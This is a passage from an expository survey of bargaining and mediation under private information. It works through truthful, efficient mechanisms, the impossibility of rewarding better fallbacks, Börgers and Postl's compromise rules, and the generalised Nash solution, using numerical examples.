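Correlation between the parties' types therefore restricts a mediator, whereas it helps an auctioneer. Kattwinkel and colleagues prove that any rule that is truthful under correlated types is also truthful when the types are independent and each type is as common as before. The reverse is false. Suppose party 1 gets the prize when the reports match, and the parties are of opposite types 60 per cent of the time. A strong party 1 then thinks its opponent is probably weak, so it wins 40 per cent of the time if it reports honestly and 60 per cent if it claims to be weak. An auctioneer can fine a dishonest bidder and keep the money, but a mediator who takes part of the prize from one party has to give it to the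 other, who may then prefer to lie.

### What is left when power is equal

In a symmetric problem with a linear frontier, the constant-sum game is the same for both parties, so v₁ = v₂ = 0.5. By van Damme and Lang's Corollary 3, if every pair of types can occur, a symmetric efficient mechanism must be interim equivalent to a 50/50 lottery over the parties' favourite agreements, meaning that it gives every type the same expected payoff as the lottery.

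With two types, the coin toss is the only such mechanism. With more types there can be others. If each party is equally likely to be strong, middling or weak, independently of the other, the mediator could let strong beat middling, middling beat weak and weak beat strong, and toss a coin when the types are the same. Each party wins half the time whatever it reports, so nobody has a reason to lie, but no type does better than with a coin toss.

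Since a constant lottery does just as well, the mediator does not need to ask the bargainers to report their private information. This helps if the information is sensitive, for example if one firm has a confidential offer from the other's main competitor. The mediator also has no secrets to keep and no threats of breakdown to carry out.

In the dollar problem, the same result makes private attitudes to risk irrelevant. If everyone knows that both players prefer a coin toss to 25 cents each, the only symmetric and efficient solution is the coin toss, whereas with known preferences the more risk-averse player would have the better chance. Privately improving one's BATNA does not raise one's expected payoff either. A party that privately raises its fallback from 0.15 to 0.40 still expects 0.5. Van Damme and Lang call the advice to improve one's BATNA incomplete rather than wrong, because their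 model does not let the parties invest in their fallbacks.

A mediator could not favour the party with the better fallback even slightly without causing breakdowns. Kattwinkel and colleagues find that a principal who starts out indifferent between two options cannot gain by consulting the agents if the value of choosing one option over the other is the sum of a term that depends on one agent's type and a term that depends on the other's. In the budget example, the manager learns nothing useful if each department head knows only about the returns of their own department. "Favour the stronger party" has this additive form. Suppose the value of awarding the prize to party 1 rather than party 2 is +1 if only party 1 is strong, −1 if only party 2 is strong, and 0 otherwise. This value is the sum of two terms, one for each party. Party 1's term is 0.5 if it is strong and −0.5 if it is weak, and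 party 2's term is −0.5 if it is strong and 0.5 if it is weak. Because every type of a party wins equally often, these terms cancel out on average.

A small risk of breakdown would let the mediator reward strength a little, as the rules in the previous section do. Van Damme and Lang do not find such nearly efficient rules attractive, because the parties would want to renegotiate after any breakdown. The section "When the mediator can only recommend" returns to this argument.

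### Pairs of types that cannot occur

Theorem 1 assumes that every pair of types is possible. Suppose instead that exactly one party is strong, and that it is equally likely to be either of them. The fallbacks are now perfectly negatively correlated. Each party can work out the other's type from its own, and only the mediator is ignorant. The mediator can use the Nash split when the reports differ and end the talks when they match. These are party 1's chances of the prize:

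| | Party 2 reports strong | Party 2 reports weak |
|---|---|---|
| Party 1 reports strong | breakdown | 0.625 |
| Party 1 reports weak | 0.375 | breakdown |

A weak party gets 0.375 if it reports honestly. If it claims to be strong, the reports match, the talks break down, and it gets 0.15. A strong party gets 0.625 if it reports honestly and 0.40 if it claims to be weak. Each party therefore does better by reporting honestly. The rule is also efficient, because honest reports never match. Van Damme and Lang show that in this kind of example the strong party's share can lie anywhere between its own fallback and 1 minus the weak party's fallback, here between 0.40 and 0.85.

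Another advantage of Nash's share of 0.625 is that the rule has no dishonest equilibrium. A strong party that reports strength gets 0.625 if the other reports weakness and 0.40 if the other reports strength. If it reported weakness, it would get 0.40 and 0.375 in the same cases. It therefore does best to report strength whatever the other party does, and the weak party's best response is to admit its weakness.

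The proof of Theorem 1 fails here because the payoffs no longer add up to 1 in every cell. After matching reports the two parties together get 0.55, so the mediator can punish both at once. If the mediator had to award the prize after every pair of reports, including pairs that should never occur, the game would be constant-sum again, so every type of a party would expect the same payoff. Kattwinkel and colleagues do not need to assume that every pair of types is possible, because their principal has to choose one of the two options in every case.

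A mediator who must always award the prize may have no acceptable rule. If the strong fallback rises from 0.40 to 0.60 and exactly one party is still strong, disagreement gives the parties only 0.75 in total, so an agreement is always better. But if the mediator always awards the prize, each party expects the same payoff whether it is strong or weak, and a strong type accepts only if that payoff is at least 0.60. Since either party could be the strong one, both would need at least 0.60, which adds up to more than the prize. Van Damme and Lang's Proposition 4 shows more generally that, with a linear frontier, if no single lottery gives both parties more than disagreement at every possible pair of types, then no mechanism that is efficient after every pair of reports is acceptable to all types. If the mediator can instead end the talks after matching reports, it can give the strong party Nash's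 share, now 0.725, and both parties accept.

A similar threat works almost as well when matching pairs are possible but rare. Suppose again that the parties are of opposite types 90 per cent of the time. Full efficiency gives every type the same payoff. Suppose instead that the mediator uses Nash's split when the reports are opposite and tosses a coin when both parties report weakness. When both report strength, the mediator ends the talks 40 per cent of the time and otherwise tosses a coin. A weak party expects 0.3875 from honesty and 0.3865 from claiming to be strong, so it tells the truth. A strong party expects about 0.61. Two strong parties meet 5 per cent of the time, so only 2 per cent of all mediations break down. With independent types, the same split requires breakdown in nearly 18 per cent. When fallbacks are strongly negatively correlated, a mediator who can commit to a rare breakdown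 can therefore reward strength and lose very little efficiency.

### A curved frontier

Suppose the parties can now agree on a compromise worth 0.7 to each, instead of only dividing the chance of winning. The Pareto frontier then runs from (0, 1) to (0.7, 0.7) to (1, 0), with a kink at the compromise. The earlier result still holds when types are independent, because the proof for that case did not use the shape of the frontier. By van Damme and Lang's Theorem 2, it also still holds for correlated types if at least one party has only two types.

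Suppose party 1 is either type A or type B. If one report gives party 2 a higher payoff than another when party 1 reports A, it must give party 2 a lower payoff when party 1 reports B, since otherwise party 2 would never make the worse report. Party 2 will therefore make the reports that do well against A when it thinks A is likely. On the frontier, whatever is better for party 2 is worse for party 1. So the reports that hurt type A are most common when party 1 is type A, and party 1 would then gain by claiming to be type B. The mechanism can be truthful only if party 1 learns nothing about party 2's type from its own type, and the result for independent types then applies.

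With three types on each side, an efficient mechanism can be type-dependent. Van Damme and Lang's example has one weak type, w, and two strong types, s₁ and s₂. The parties are almost always of opposite strength. If the rarest pairs each have a probability of 0.01, the probabilities are:

| | Party 2 is s₁ | Party 2 is s₂ | Party 2 is w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 is s₁ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| Party 1 is s₂ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
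| Party 1 is w | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.04 |

When a strong party meets a weak one, the mediator gives the strong party the prize with probability 1/6 and otherwise selects the compromise. Two weak parties get the compromise. If both parties report a strong type, party 1 gets the prize when the two names differ, and party 2 gets it when they are the same. The resulting payoffs, with party 1's first, are:

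| | Party 2 reports s₁ | Party 2 reports s₂ | Party 2 reports w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 reports s₁ | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.75, 0.583) |
| Party 1 reports s₂ | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.75, 0.583) |
| Party 1 reports w | (0.583, 0.75) | (0.583, 0.75) | (0.7, 0.7) |

Every cell lies on the frontier, so the mechanism is efficient. A strong party expects 0.73 from reporting honestly or claiming the other strong name, and 0.69 from claiming to be weak. A weak party expects 0.59 from reporting honestly and 0.52 from claiming either strong name. Neither gains by lying, and a strong party expects more than a weak one. The example works for any disagreement payoffs up to 0.5.

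A weak party that claims to be strong will probably face an opponent that really is strong. The mediator would like to punish the lie by giving each party 0.5, but this is inefficient because the compromise gives each 0.7. Giving the prize to either party is efficient, so the mediator can use the reported strong names to decide who gets it. A lying party cannot know which strong name its opponent will report, so it faces a gamble between two efficient outcomes and expects about 0.5. With a single strong name, the mediator would have to choose one point on the frontier for two reports of strength, and any point would be generous to at least one party. On a linear frontier, the gamble would not punish the liar, because the average of two points on a straight line is also on the line.

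The two strong types can have identical fallbacks and beliefs and differ only in name. An axiom behind the generalised Nash solution, discussed in a later section, requires that splitting one type into two like these make no difference. Van Damme and Lang take their example as a reason to be wary of that axiom.

They also describe their mechanism as symmetric, but it is not quite, because party 2 gets the prize when both parties report s₁. Using three strong names instead of two fixes this. If both parties report the same strong name, they get the compromise. Otherwise s₁ beats s₂, s₂ beats s₃ and s₃ beats s₁. When opposite types are almost certain, a weak party that claims to be strong expects about (0.7 + 1 + 0)/3, or 0.567, less than the 0.583 it gets by reporting honestly. So on a curved frontier, equal power does not force the mediator to ignore fallbacks.

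Rewarding strength in this way still lowers each party's expected payoff before it learns its type, from the 0.7 that the compromise always gives to about 0.66 in van Damme and Lang's mechanism. On a curved frontier, a mechanism can be efficient for every pair of types and still give every type less than the compromise. For example, if the mediator gives party 1 the prize when two independent reports match, and party 2 the prize when they differ, each outcome is efficient, but every type expects 0.5.

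Van Damme and Lang give more weight to their result for linear frontiers than to these exceptions because axiomatic derivations of bargaining solutions often use linear problems, as Nash's proof does. They expect future theories for parties with private information to do so too.

### Three parties

Theorem 1 also fails with more than two parties, unless their types are independent. Van Damme and Lang give an example with a single prize and three parties, each of which gets 0 from disagreement if it is weak and somewhat less than 1/3 if it is strong. The parties tend to be of the same type. In one version, all three are weak with probability 0.30 and all three are strong with probability 0.25. Each combination with exactly one strong party has probability 0.05, and each combination with exactly two has probability 0.10.

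If all the reports agree, the mediator gives each party a one-third chance of the prize. If one party's report differs from the other two, that party gets nothing and the other two toss a coin for the prize. The mediator always awards the prize, so the mechanism is efficient. A weak party expects 0.30 from reporting honestly and 0.17 from claiming to be strong. A strong party expects 0.37 from reporting honestly and 0.23 from claiming to be weak. The mechanism is therefore truthful. A strong party does better than a weak one because it is less likely to be the one whose report differs.

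With three parties, the payoffs still add up to 1, but one party's loss no longer goes entirely to a single opponent. The mediator can punish an unusual report by dividing the prize between the two parties whose reports agree. In a two-party dispute, there is no majority for the mediator to reward.

The number of parties matters in a similar way when money is available and one party can dictate the mechanism. Van Damme and Lang cite Sergei Severinov (2008), who showed that this party can usually capture the entire surplus when there are at least three parties and their types are correlated. It cannot do so with two parties when every pair of types is possible, because it would have to hold the other party to its disagreement payoff. That payoff varies with the other party's type, but by the same theorem the payoff from an efficient mechanism cannot.

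### Trade that is sometimes a mistake

The best-known impossibility result about private information in bargaining, from Myerson and Satterthwaite's *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983), concerns a different difficulty. A seller owns an object that a buyer may value more. Each knows only its own value, the values are independent, and the buyer can pay money. If the ranges of possible values overlap, no truthful mechanism that both parties would accept can make them trade exactly when the buyer values the object more, unless an outsider provides a subsidy. When each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the subsidy must average at least 1/6, which equals the average gain from efficient trade. Without a subsidy, the best they can do is trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4, which secures about 84 per cent of the possible gains.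 They can achieve this by each naming a price and trading at the average of the two whenever the buyer's price is higher.

The assumption that values spread over a range is essential. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the object is worth 1 or 4 to the seller and 0 or 3 to the buyer, all equally likely. Both gain from trade only if the seller's value is 1 and the buyer's is 3, and a fixed price of 2, which either side may refuse, produces trade only then. But if every value in the overlapping ranges is possible, however unlikely, no mechanism can be fully efficient.

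In the trading problem, the efficient outcome depends on what the parties know, because it is sometimes best for the seller to keep the object. A mechanism that ignored the parties' reports would sometimes choose the wrong outcome. In van Damme and Lang's model, agreement is always best, so a mechanism can ignore the reports and still be efficient and acceptable to everyone. Under the conditions of Theorem 1, however, the mediator cannot make an efficient agreement depend on the parties' disagreement payoffs.

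When the buyer always values the object more than the seller, a fixed price can ensure that they trade. For example, if the seller's value lies between 0 and 0.4 and the buyer's between 0.6 and 1, a price of 0.5 always leads to trade and leaves both better off. Van Damme and Lang show that in this setting, with finitely many types and a buyer who has enough money, every efficient mechanism that both sides accept always leads to trade, with a payment that does not depend on their types.

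The theorem may require the buyer to have a great deal of money. If the object is worth 1 to the buyer, the seller has no cash, and the buyer assigns every seller type a probability of at least 10 per cent, the buyer must have more than 10. With less money, efficient mechanisms can again be type-dependent. In one of van Damme and Lang's examples, a prize is worth 1 to party 1, who has 1 unit of money, and 0.4 to party 2, who has none. Giving party 2 both the prize and the money lowers the total payoff but is efficient, because party 1 has no money left to buy the prize back. The mediator can use this outcome to deter lies, much as the gamble over the prize deters them on the curved frontier.

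Correlation does not restore efficiency when the parties keep a stronger right to walk away. *Veto Constraint in Mechanism Design* (Compte and Jehiel, 2009) studies parties who know the size of a pie but not each other's outside options. Each can always veto the outcome and take its outside option, and no outsider adds money. The paper finds that some inefficiency is inevitable, whatever the form of the correlation, as long as private information is dispersed. Outside options of 0.15 and 0.40 would not cause this problem, because an even split of a divisible pie of size 1 would always give each party more than its outside option.

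## When the fallback is sometimes the best outcome

In most of the disputes so far, everyone knew that some agreement was better for both parties than disagreement, so a mediator could usually reward a good fallback only by wasting something. This changes in the prize problem if the strong party's fallback rises from 0.40 to 0.60 and the weak party's stays at 0.15, with independent and equally likely types. Two strong parties then get 1.20 in total if they fail to agree and only 1 if one of them gets the prize, so the mediator does best to end their talks. For any other pair, awarding the prize is still better.

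The mediator can now reward strength without waste, because the breakdown that deters false claims of strength is one it wants anyway. Suppose it ends the talks when both parties report strength, tosses a coin when both report weakness, and gives a strong party the prize with probability 0.65 against a weak one. A weak party expects 0.425 from honesty and 0.40 from claiming strength. A strong party expects 0.625 from honesty and 0.425 from claiming weakness. It takes part because 0.625 is more than its fallback.

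This example has only two types, and the gap between them leaves the mediator some room. Börgers and Postl (2009), in *Efficient compromising*, studied the case where the private value can lie anywhere in a range. In their example, one partner ranks an Italian restaurant first, an English one second and a Chinese one third, and the other partner has the opposite ranking. Each knows the other's ranking, but not how much the other likes the English restaurant. Each partner gets a payoff of 1 from its favourite, 0 from its worst option, and t, its type, from the English restaurant, which is the compromise. The types are drawn independently from the same distribution, which covers the whole range from 0 to 1.

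The compromise plays the role that disagreement played in the prize problem, but there is no participation constraint because both parties must accept whatever the mediator selects. In van Damme and Lang's model, by contrast, everyone knows what a compromise is worth.

An even-handed mediator maximises the sum of the two payoffs. Either party's favourite gives a sum of 1, so the mediator should choose the compromise when t₁ + t₂ is more than 1 and one of the favourites when it is less. Börgers and Postl call any such rule first-best. In the terms used earlier, it is ex ante efficient against all rules. A mediator who uses this sum assumes that moving from the worst outcome to the best is equally important for both parties.

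### Probability as a currency

Suppose the mediator applies the first-best rule to the reports and tosses a coin between the two favourites whenever the rule rejects the compromise. If types are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a party that reports r gets the compromise with probability r. A party of type 0.6 expects 0.56 from reporting honestly but 0.60 from reporting 1, which makes the compromise certain. A party of type 0.4 expects 0.46 from reporting honestly but 0.50 from reporting 0. In general, parties with types above 0.5 do best by reporting 1, and those with types below 0.5 do best by reporting 0.

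To prevent this, the mediator has to make the parties give something up for the compromise, and all they can give up is some of their chance of getting their favourite. Börgers and Postl start from the coin toss, which gives each party a 0.5 chance of its favourite. If party 1 gives up 0.5 and party 2 gives up 0.3, the compromise happens with probability 0.8, and party 2 keeps a 0.2 chance of its favourite. The compromise works like a public good, such as a park that two neighbours pay for and both use. But neither party can give up more than 0.5, because a probability cannot fall below zero. Bargaining over several decisions would give the parties more to trade with, as the section "Bargaining over several issues at once" explains.

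Write p(t) for the chance that a party of type t gets its favourite and q(t) for the chance that it gets the compromise, both averaged over the other party's honest reports. Its interim payoff is U(t) = p(t) + t q(t). Börgers and Postl's Lemma 1 gives the truthfulness conditions. First, q(t) must never fall as t rises. Second, for any two types t < t′,

t [q(t′) − q(t)] ≤ p(t) − p(t′) ≤ t′ [q(t′) − q(t)].

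With t = 0.15 and t′ = 0.40, this is the inequality that governed breakdown in the prize problem. The higher type gets the compromise more often and its favourite less often, a trade-off that is worthwhile for the higher type but not for the lower one.

Lemma 2 applies this to types that are very close together. A party whose type is slightly higher can copy its neighbour's report and gain q(t) for each unit of difference, so U′(t) = q(t) wherever q is continuous. Lemma 3 adds up these small differences, starting from the highest type:

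p(t) = p(1) + q(1) − t q(t) − ∫ₜ¹ q(s) ds.

Once the mediator has decided how often each type gets the compromise, it can choose only the payoff of the highest type, p(1) + q(1), because truthfulness determines the rest.

### Why no first-best rule is truthful

Under a first-best rule, a party whose type is close to 1 gets the compromise almost every time, so the highest type must have a payoff of 1. Lemma 3 then determines p(t) for every type. All truthful first-best rules, if any exist, must therefore give each party its favourite equally often on average.

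To find out how often that is, Börgers and Postl construct a rule that satisfies Lemma 3 without checking whether its probabilities sum to 1. The rule selects the compromise when t₁ + t₂ is more than 1. Otherwise it gives party 1 its favourite with probability 1 − t₂ and party 2 its favourite with probability 1 − t₁. Party 1 in effect chooses between the compromise, worth t₁, and its favourite with probability 1 − t₂. It prefers the compromise exactly when t₁ + t₂ is more than 1, so it does best by reporting honestly, whatever party 2 reports.

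Suppose both types are 0.3. The compromise would give the parties only 0.6 in total, so the rule excludes it and assigns each party its favourite with probability 0.7. These probabilities add up to 1.4. When the types sum to less than 1, the assigned probabilities add up to 2 − t₁ − t₂, which is more than 1. For all other pairs, they add up to exactly 1. The average total is therefore more than 1. Any truthful first-best rule would have to assign the same probabilities on average, so no such rule exists.

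With uniform types, the compromise happens half the time and each party is owed its favourite a third of the time, so these probabilities add up to 7/6. If the parties had money, the mediator could cover the extra 1/6 by charging everyone the same fee, without affecting anyone's report. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed in 1979 that money makes the first-best possible in such problems if nobody can refuse to take part. Without money, the mediator would have to cut each party's chance of its favourite by 1/12, but parties with types above about 0.91 are owed less than that.

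### The best truthful rule

When money is available, a mediator can turn any scheme that balances on average into one that balances for every pair of types. Without money, the same construction would produce negative probabilities, so Börgers and Postl computed the best truthful rule, called the second-best, numerically. For uniformly distributed types, they used 80 equally spaced types for each party and solved a linear programme for the probabilities of the three outcomes at each of the 6,400 pairs.

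The second-best rule is almost the same as the first-best rule, differing only in the extreme corners, where one party likes the compromise very much and the other hardly at all. It never chooses the compromise if either type is 11/160 (about 0.07) or lower, and has only a very small chance of choosing it at 13/160. Its total payoff is about 0.015 per cent lower than the first-best.

A slightly simpler rule shows why such a small change is enough. Let the mediator select the compromise when the types add up to at least 1 and neither is below a cutoff c. A party of type 1 now gets the compromise with probability 1 − c, so its payoff falls from 1 to 1 − c. By Lemma 3, the payoffs of nearly all other types fall by almost as much. The mediator has promised about 2c less probability in total, and a cutoff of roughly 0.087 covers the shortfall of 1/6. But the outcome changes for fewer than 1 per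 cent of pairs, and in those the compromise was only slightly better than the alternatives. If the types are 0.95 and 0.08, the compromise would give the parties 1.03 in total, but the mediator gives the second party its favourite, for a total of 1. Börgers and Postl find that 0.087 is the best cutoff for rules of this kind and that the loss is about 0.019 per cent.

These percentages are small partly because the total payoff is 1 even if the mediator ignores the reports. With uniform types the first-best total is 7/6, so responding to the parties' types can add at most 1/6. The second-best rule still loses only about 0.1 per cent of that gain.

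Börgers and Postl repeated the calculation for 100 distributions, some concentrated near one end of the range, some in the middle and some at both ends. In every case, the second-best rule differed from the first-best rule only in the corners, and the loss was below 0.025 per cent. An even-handed mediator whose decision binds both parties can therefore respond to their private values with almost no loss.

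Such a rule is harder to explain to the parties. When the mediator rejects the compromise, the probabilities of choosing each party's favourite have to give both parties an incentive to report truthfully, and in the computed solution these probabilities follow no particular pattern. The mediator also has to know the distribution of types to set them.

### When a party can insist on a coin toss

With the cutoff at 0.087, every type below about 0.41 would prefer a coin toss between the two favourites to this procedure. For example, a party that gets almost nothing from the compromise expects about 0.42 from the procedure and 0.50 from the coin toss.

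If either party can insist on the coin toss, the best truthful rule selects the compromise only when the types add up to at least 1.25. With uniform types, this happens in 28 per cent of cases, compared with nearly half under the second-best rule when neither party has this right. The loss rises to 2.23 per cent of the total payoff, or almost 16 per cent of the possible gain.

The rule Börgers and Postl describe has a = 0.25 and c = 0.25, which gives the 2.23 per cent that they report. Their text gives the parameters as a = 1.25 and c = 0, but this must be a slip. They define a by requiring the types to add up to at least 1 + a, so a = 1.25 would require a sum of 2.25, and the highest possible sum is 2. They also require c to be at least a.

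The threshold and the loss are the same as in Myerson and Satterthwaite's trading problem because the two problems have the same mathematical structure. If we treat party 1's type as the buyer's value and 1 minus party 2's type as the seller's value, the compromise is efficient exactly when trade is.

In all 100 distributions, the right to insist on a coin toss reduced the total payoff more than the limit on what the parties can pay did. Adding that limit to the participation constraint did not reduce the total payoff any further. Private information therefore lowers the total payoff in this problem mainly because the parties can walk out, and much less because they lack money.

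### A mediator who favours one side

When an even-handed mediator rejects the compromise, the parties' total payoff is 1 whichever of them gets its favourite, so the mediator can choose between the favourites purely to reward honesty. A partial mediator cannot do this, because it puts weight λ > 0.5 on party 1's payoff and only 1 − λ on party 2's. Its first-best rule selects the compromise when λt₁ + (1 − λ)t₂ exceeds λ, and party 1's favourite otherwise. Party 2 never gets its own favourite, so it loses nothing by overstating its type. It prefers the compromise to its worst outcome whatever its type, so it always claims a type of 1. With λ = 0.6 and uniform types, this raises the chance of the compromise for a party 2 of type 0.5 from one third to two thirds.

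The second-best rule must therefore sometimes select party 2's favourite, although the mediator would prefer party 1's. Börgers and Postl computed the loss for 52 weights from 0.5 to about 0.99. It rises to a maximum of about 5 per cent and then falls, because a mediator who strongly favours party 1 seldom wants the compromise and has less need to know the parties' types. A mediator who ignored the reports and always selected party 1's favourite would lose at most 14.3 per cent, so where its loss is largest, the second-best rule gives up at least about a third of what the reports could add.

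Interim efficiency also allows the mediator to give different weights to different types of the same party. In one of Börgers and Postl's two examples, the weight equals the type, and all types below 0.5 do best to report 0.5, because a higher report raises their chances of both the compromise and their favourite. In the other, the weight is 1 minus the type, and the same types do best to report 0. Börgers and Postl suspect, but do not prove, that the first-best rule fails for most such weights.

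### Simpler rules and other compromises

Under the second-best rule, honesty is best only on average over the other party's possible reports. *Efficient compromising* does not determine how much a mediator loses by requiring that honesty be best whatever the other party reports. *Strategy-proof compromises* (2011) studies the same model under this stricter requirement. The only ex post efficient rules that meet it are dictatorial. The rules that meet it without randomising over the compromise are simple threshold rules.

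Under a simple rule of this kind, the mediator asks each party whether it prefers the compromise to a coin toss between the two parties' favourite outcomes. If both say yes, they get the compromise. Otherwise, the mediator tosses the coin. A party has no reason to lie, because its answer matters only when the other has said yes, and a truthful answer then gets it the option it prefers. Neither party would want to walk out. With uniform types, this rule loses 1/28 of the total payoff.

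| Rule, with uniform types | Selects the compromise when | Loss of total payoff | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-best (not truthful) | types add up to more than 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Second-best | the same, except in the extreme corners | 0.015% | 99.9% |
| Best truthful rule if either party can insist on a coin toss | types add up to at least 1.25 | 2.23% | 84% |
| One question to each party | both types are at least 0.5 | 3.57% | 75% |
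| Coin toss | never | 14.3% | 0 |

When the parties can walk out, asking the single question works nearly as well as using the best rule, and the mediator does not need to know how the types are distributed.

Compromise becomes harder if the parties' rankings are also private. According to *Strategically Simple Mechanisms* (2018), when there are three alternatives, no rule without lotteries can treat two voters alike and make honesty best for each of them whatever the other does. Under a slightly weaker requirement, two voters who disagree about the best alternative can settle on one that both rank second. But they may also end up with an alternative that both like less than another.

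All of these rules need a third option. Azrieli, Jain and Kim (2025), in *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society*, consider a vote on whether to replace the status quo with a reform. A truthful rule can respond on average only to whether a voter favours the reform, because otherwise every supporter would make whichever report gave the reform the best chance. With two voters, if the rule has to treat them alike, it is always best to require either both votes for the reform or just one. With three or more voters, taking strength of preference into account can help if some voters usually have more at stake than others. With three or more alternatives, it can help even when the voters are alike. *Ordinal versus Cardinal Voting Rules* (Semin Kim, 2013) constructs a truthful rule that gives voters a higher total payoff than any rule based on rankings alone. When there are three alternatives,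 each voter gives 1 point to the best, 0 to the worst and one of two fixed scores to the middle one.

The options may also lie along a line, like a tariff or an interest rate, with each party privately knowing its favourite point. Carrasco and Fuchs (2008), in *Dividing and Discarding*, study this problem when each favourite is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The mediator asks both parties whether their favourite is left or right of the midpoint. If they agree, it discards the other half and repeats the question for the remaining half. If they disagree, it selects the current midpoint. Parties with favourites at 0.1 and 0.4 both answer "left" to the first question, then disagree about the new midpoint, 0.25, so the mediator selects it.

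The party at 0.4 would have done better to answer "right" at first, since the procedure would then have stopped at 0.5. But if the other party's favourite had been 0.8, the same lie would have moved the outcome from 0.5 to 0.75. Carrasco and Fuchs prove that honesty is the best strategy on average, and that no other truthful rule in which a higher report never lowers the outcome gives a higher total payoff. Hervé Moulin's rule, which takes the median of the two favourites and 0.5, is the best rule that makes honesty optimal whatever the other party reports. It would select 0.4 here, the second party's favourite.

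In Echenique and Núñez (2026), *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, the third party knows nothing about the parties' preferences and does not ask about them, but the parties know each other's. One party proposes a set of outcomes. The other either picks one of them or replies with a set at least as large, and the first party must then choose from that set. Suppose the outcomes run from 0 to 1, and party 1 wants a low number and party 2 a high one. If party 1 proposes everything from 0 to 0.4, party 2 replies with everything from 0.6 to 1, and party 1 has to take 0.6. Party 1's best proposal is everything from 0 to 0.5, and party 2 then picks 0.5. Echenique and Núñez prove that in a broad class of problems the parties always reach a compromise of this kind, which maximizes the share of possible outcomes that the worse-off party likes less than the compromise. Party 1 has to know how party 2 would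 reply to choose the right set, so the procedure does not solve the mediator's problem when neither party knows how much the other likes the compromise.

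## The generalised Nash solution and equal-gains rules

In the prize problem with fallbacks of 0.40 and 0.15, an even-handed mediator who requires truthfulness and interim efficiency can still choose from a range of rules, from a coin toss (a = 0) to certain breakdown whenever two strong parties meet (a = 1). Strong types prefer a high a and weak types a low one. To choose a, the mediator has to decide how much a gain to one type should count against a loss to another.

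### Harsanyi and Selten's product

The oldest answer extends Nash's product from parties to types. In *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information*, Harsanyi and Selten (1972) study the equilibria of a bargaining game between two privately informed parties, keeping only those with a stability property they call strictness. An equilibrium gives every type of each party an expected payoff, which makes a list of four payoffs for the prize. Lotteries over equilibria produce more such lists, and Harsanyi and Selten lay down axioms that single out one.

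De Clippel (2010), in *Egalitarianism under Incomplete Information*, describes the procedures behind these lists as demand games, in which each party states what it wants. In a simple version for the prize, each party names a probability of winning. If the two demands total at most 1, each party gets what it named; otherwise the talks break down. One equilibrium has strong parties demanding 0.6 and weak ones 0.4. A weak party then always gets 0.4, but would average only 0.375 by demanding 0.6. This equilibrium is worse than a coin toss for weak types and no better for strong ones, who expect 0.5. Two strong parties never agree, and two weak parties leave a fifth of the prize unclaimed.

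Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, lists the axioms, most of which carry over from the theory for known types. Those that carry over are Nash's four conditions, applied to every type, and the requirement that no type do worse than under disagreement.

Two axioms are new. Under the splitting axiom, dividing a type according to a difference that does not matter should not change its payoff. For example, if we divide strong parties into those born on even dates and those born on odd dates, each new type should get what the strong type got before. Under the mixing axiom, if the same list of payoffs solves two problems that differ only in how likely the types are, it should also solve any problem whose probabilities are a mixture of theirs.

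The only solution that satisfies all the axioms maximises the product of every type's gain, each raised to the power of that type's probability:

∏ [U₁(t₁) − t₁]^p(t₁) × ∏ [U₂(t₂) − t₂]^p(t₂),

where the products run over all the types of party 1 and party 2.

The exponents follow from the splitting axiom. If all types are equally likely, Nash's reasoning gives a plain product in which each type's gain appears once. If strong types are twice as common as weak ones, we can split the strong type into two halves, each as common as the weak type. The two halves have equal gains, and each gain appears once in the product, so the strong type's gain appears twice. The product also satisfies the mixing axiom. Its logarithm is a sum weighted by the probabilities, so a list that gives the highest sum under two sets of probabilities also does so under any mixture of them.

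### Myerson's arbitrator

In 1979 Myerson kept the product but maximised it over all truthful mechanisms that meet the participation constraint. By the revelation principle, this set includes everything the parties could achieve in a demand game, and usually more. A lottery between two truthful rules is itself truthful, so the set of payoff lists is convex, and only one list maximises the product.

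Zeng, Ohnishi and colleagues (1995), in *On Arbitration for the Bayesian Collective Choice Problem*, retell Myerson's example. Two players can share the $100 cost of a public project. Everyone knows the project is worth $90 to player 2. It is worth either $90 or $30 to player 1, who alone knows which. The arbitrator can drop the project or choose, by lottery, who pays for all of it.

If the arbitrator knew player 1's value, Nash's solution would make player 1 pay half the time when the value is $90 and a fifth of the time when it is $30. If the arbitrator instead relied on player 1's report, a player 1 with the high value would expect $40 from telling the truth and $70 from claiming the low value. Under Myerson's solution, for a 90 per cent chance of the high value, the arbitrator drops the project 56 per cent of the time after a report of $30 and otherwise makes player 2 pay for everything.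 After a report of $90, player 1 pays with probability 0.505. With the high value, player 1 now expects about $39.50 from either report and has no reason to lie. With the low value, player 1 expects about $13, more than the $10 from Nash's solution. As in the prize problem, the arbitrator attaches a risk of breakdown to the claim that would improve a party's bargaining position.

### The solution for the prize

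Both types are equally likely in the prize problem, so every exponent is one half. It is enough to consider symmetric rules, because averaging an asymmetric rule with its mirror image can only raise the product. For a symmetric rule, the four factors reduce to the strong type's gain times the weak type's gain:

(0.10 + 0.0375a)(0.35 − 0.0875a).

This is 0.0350 at a = 0, rises to a maximum of 0.0365 at a = 2/3, and falls to 0.0361 at a = 1. At a = 2/3, a strong party expects 0.525 and a weak party about 0.442. When the two meet, the strong party gets the prize with probability 0.617, close to the 0.625 it would get under Nash's solution with known types. Two strong parties fail to agree two times in three, so one mediation in six breaks down.

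The same calculation works for other fallbacks. Let d be the gap between the strong and weak disagreement payoffs, and let e be the surplus that two strong parties lose if they fail to agree. In the example, d = 0.25 and e = 0.20. With q at the limit that truthfulness allows, the gains are

strong type: [4e + a(2d − e)]/8

weak type: (2d + e)(4 − a)/8.

If 2d is no larger than e, breakdown does not help even the strong type, and the mediator should toss a coin. If 2d is larger than e, the product is at its maximum when (4 − a)(2d − e) = 4e + a(2d − e), which gives

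a = 4(d − e)/(2d − e).

The solution is a = 0 if the formula gives a negative number and a = 1 if it gives more than 1. The mediator therefore ignores fallbacks when d is at most e, and always lets talks between two strong parties break down when d is at least 1.5e.

The solution changes quickly between these limits. When a strong party's fallback is 0.40, the solution is the coin toss if a weak party's fallback is 0.20, but two strong parties never agree if it is 0.10. A mediator who is slightly wrong about the fallbacks could choose a very different rule.

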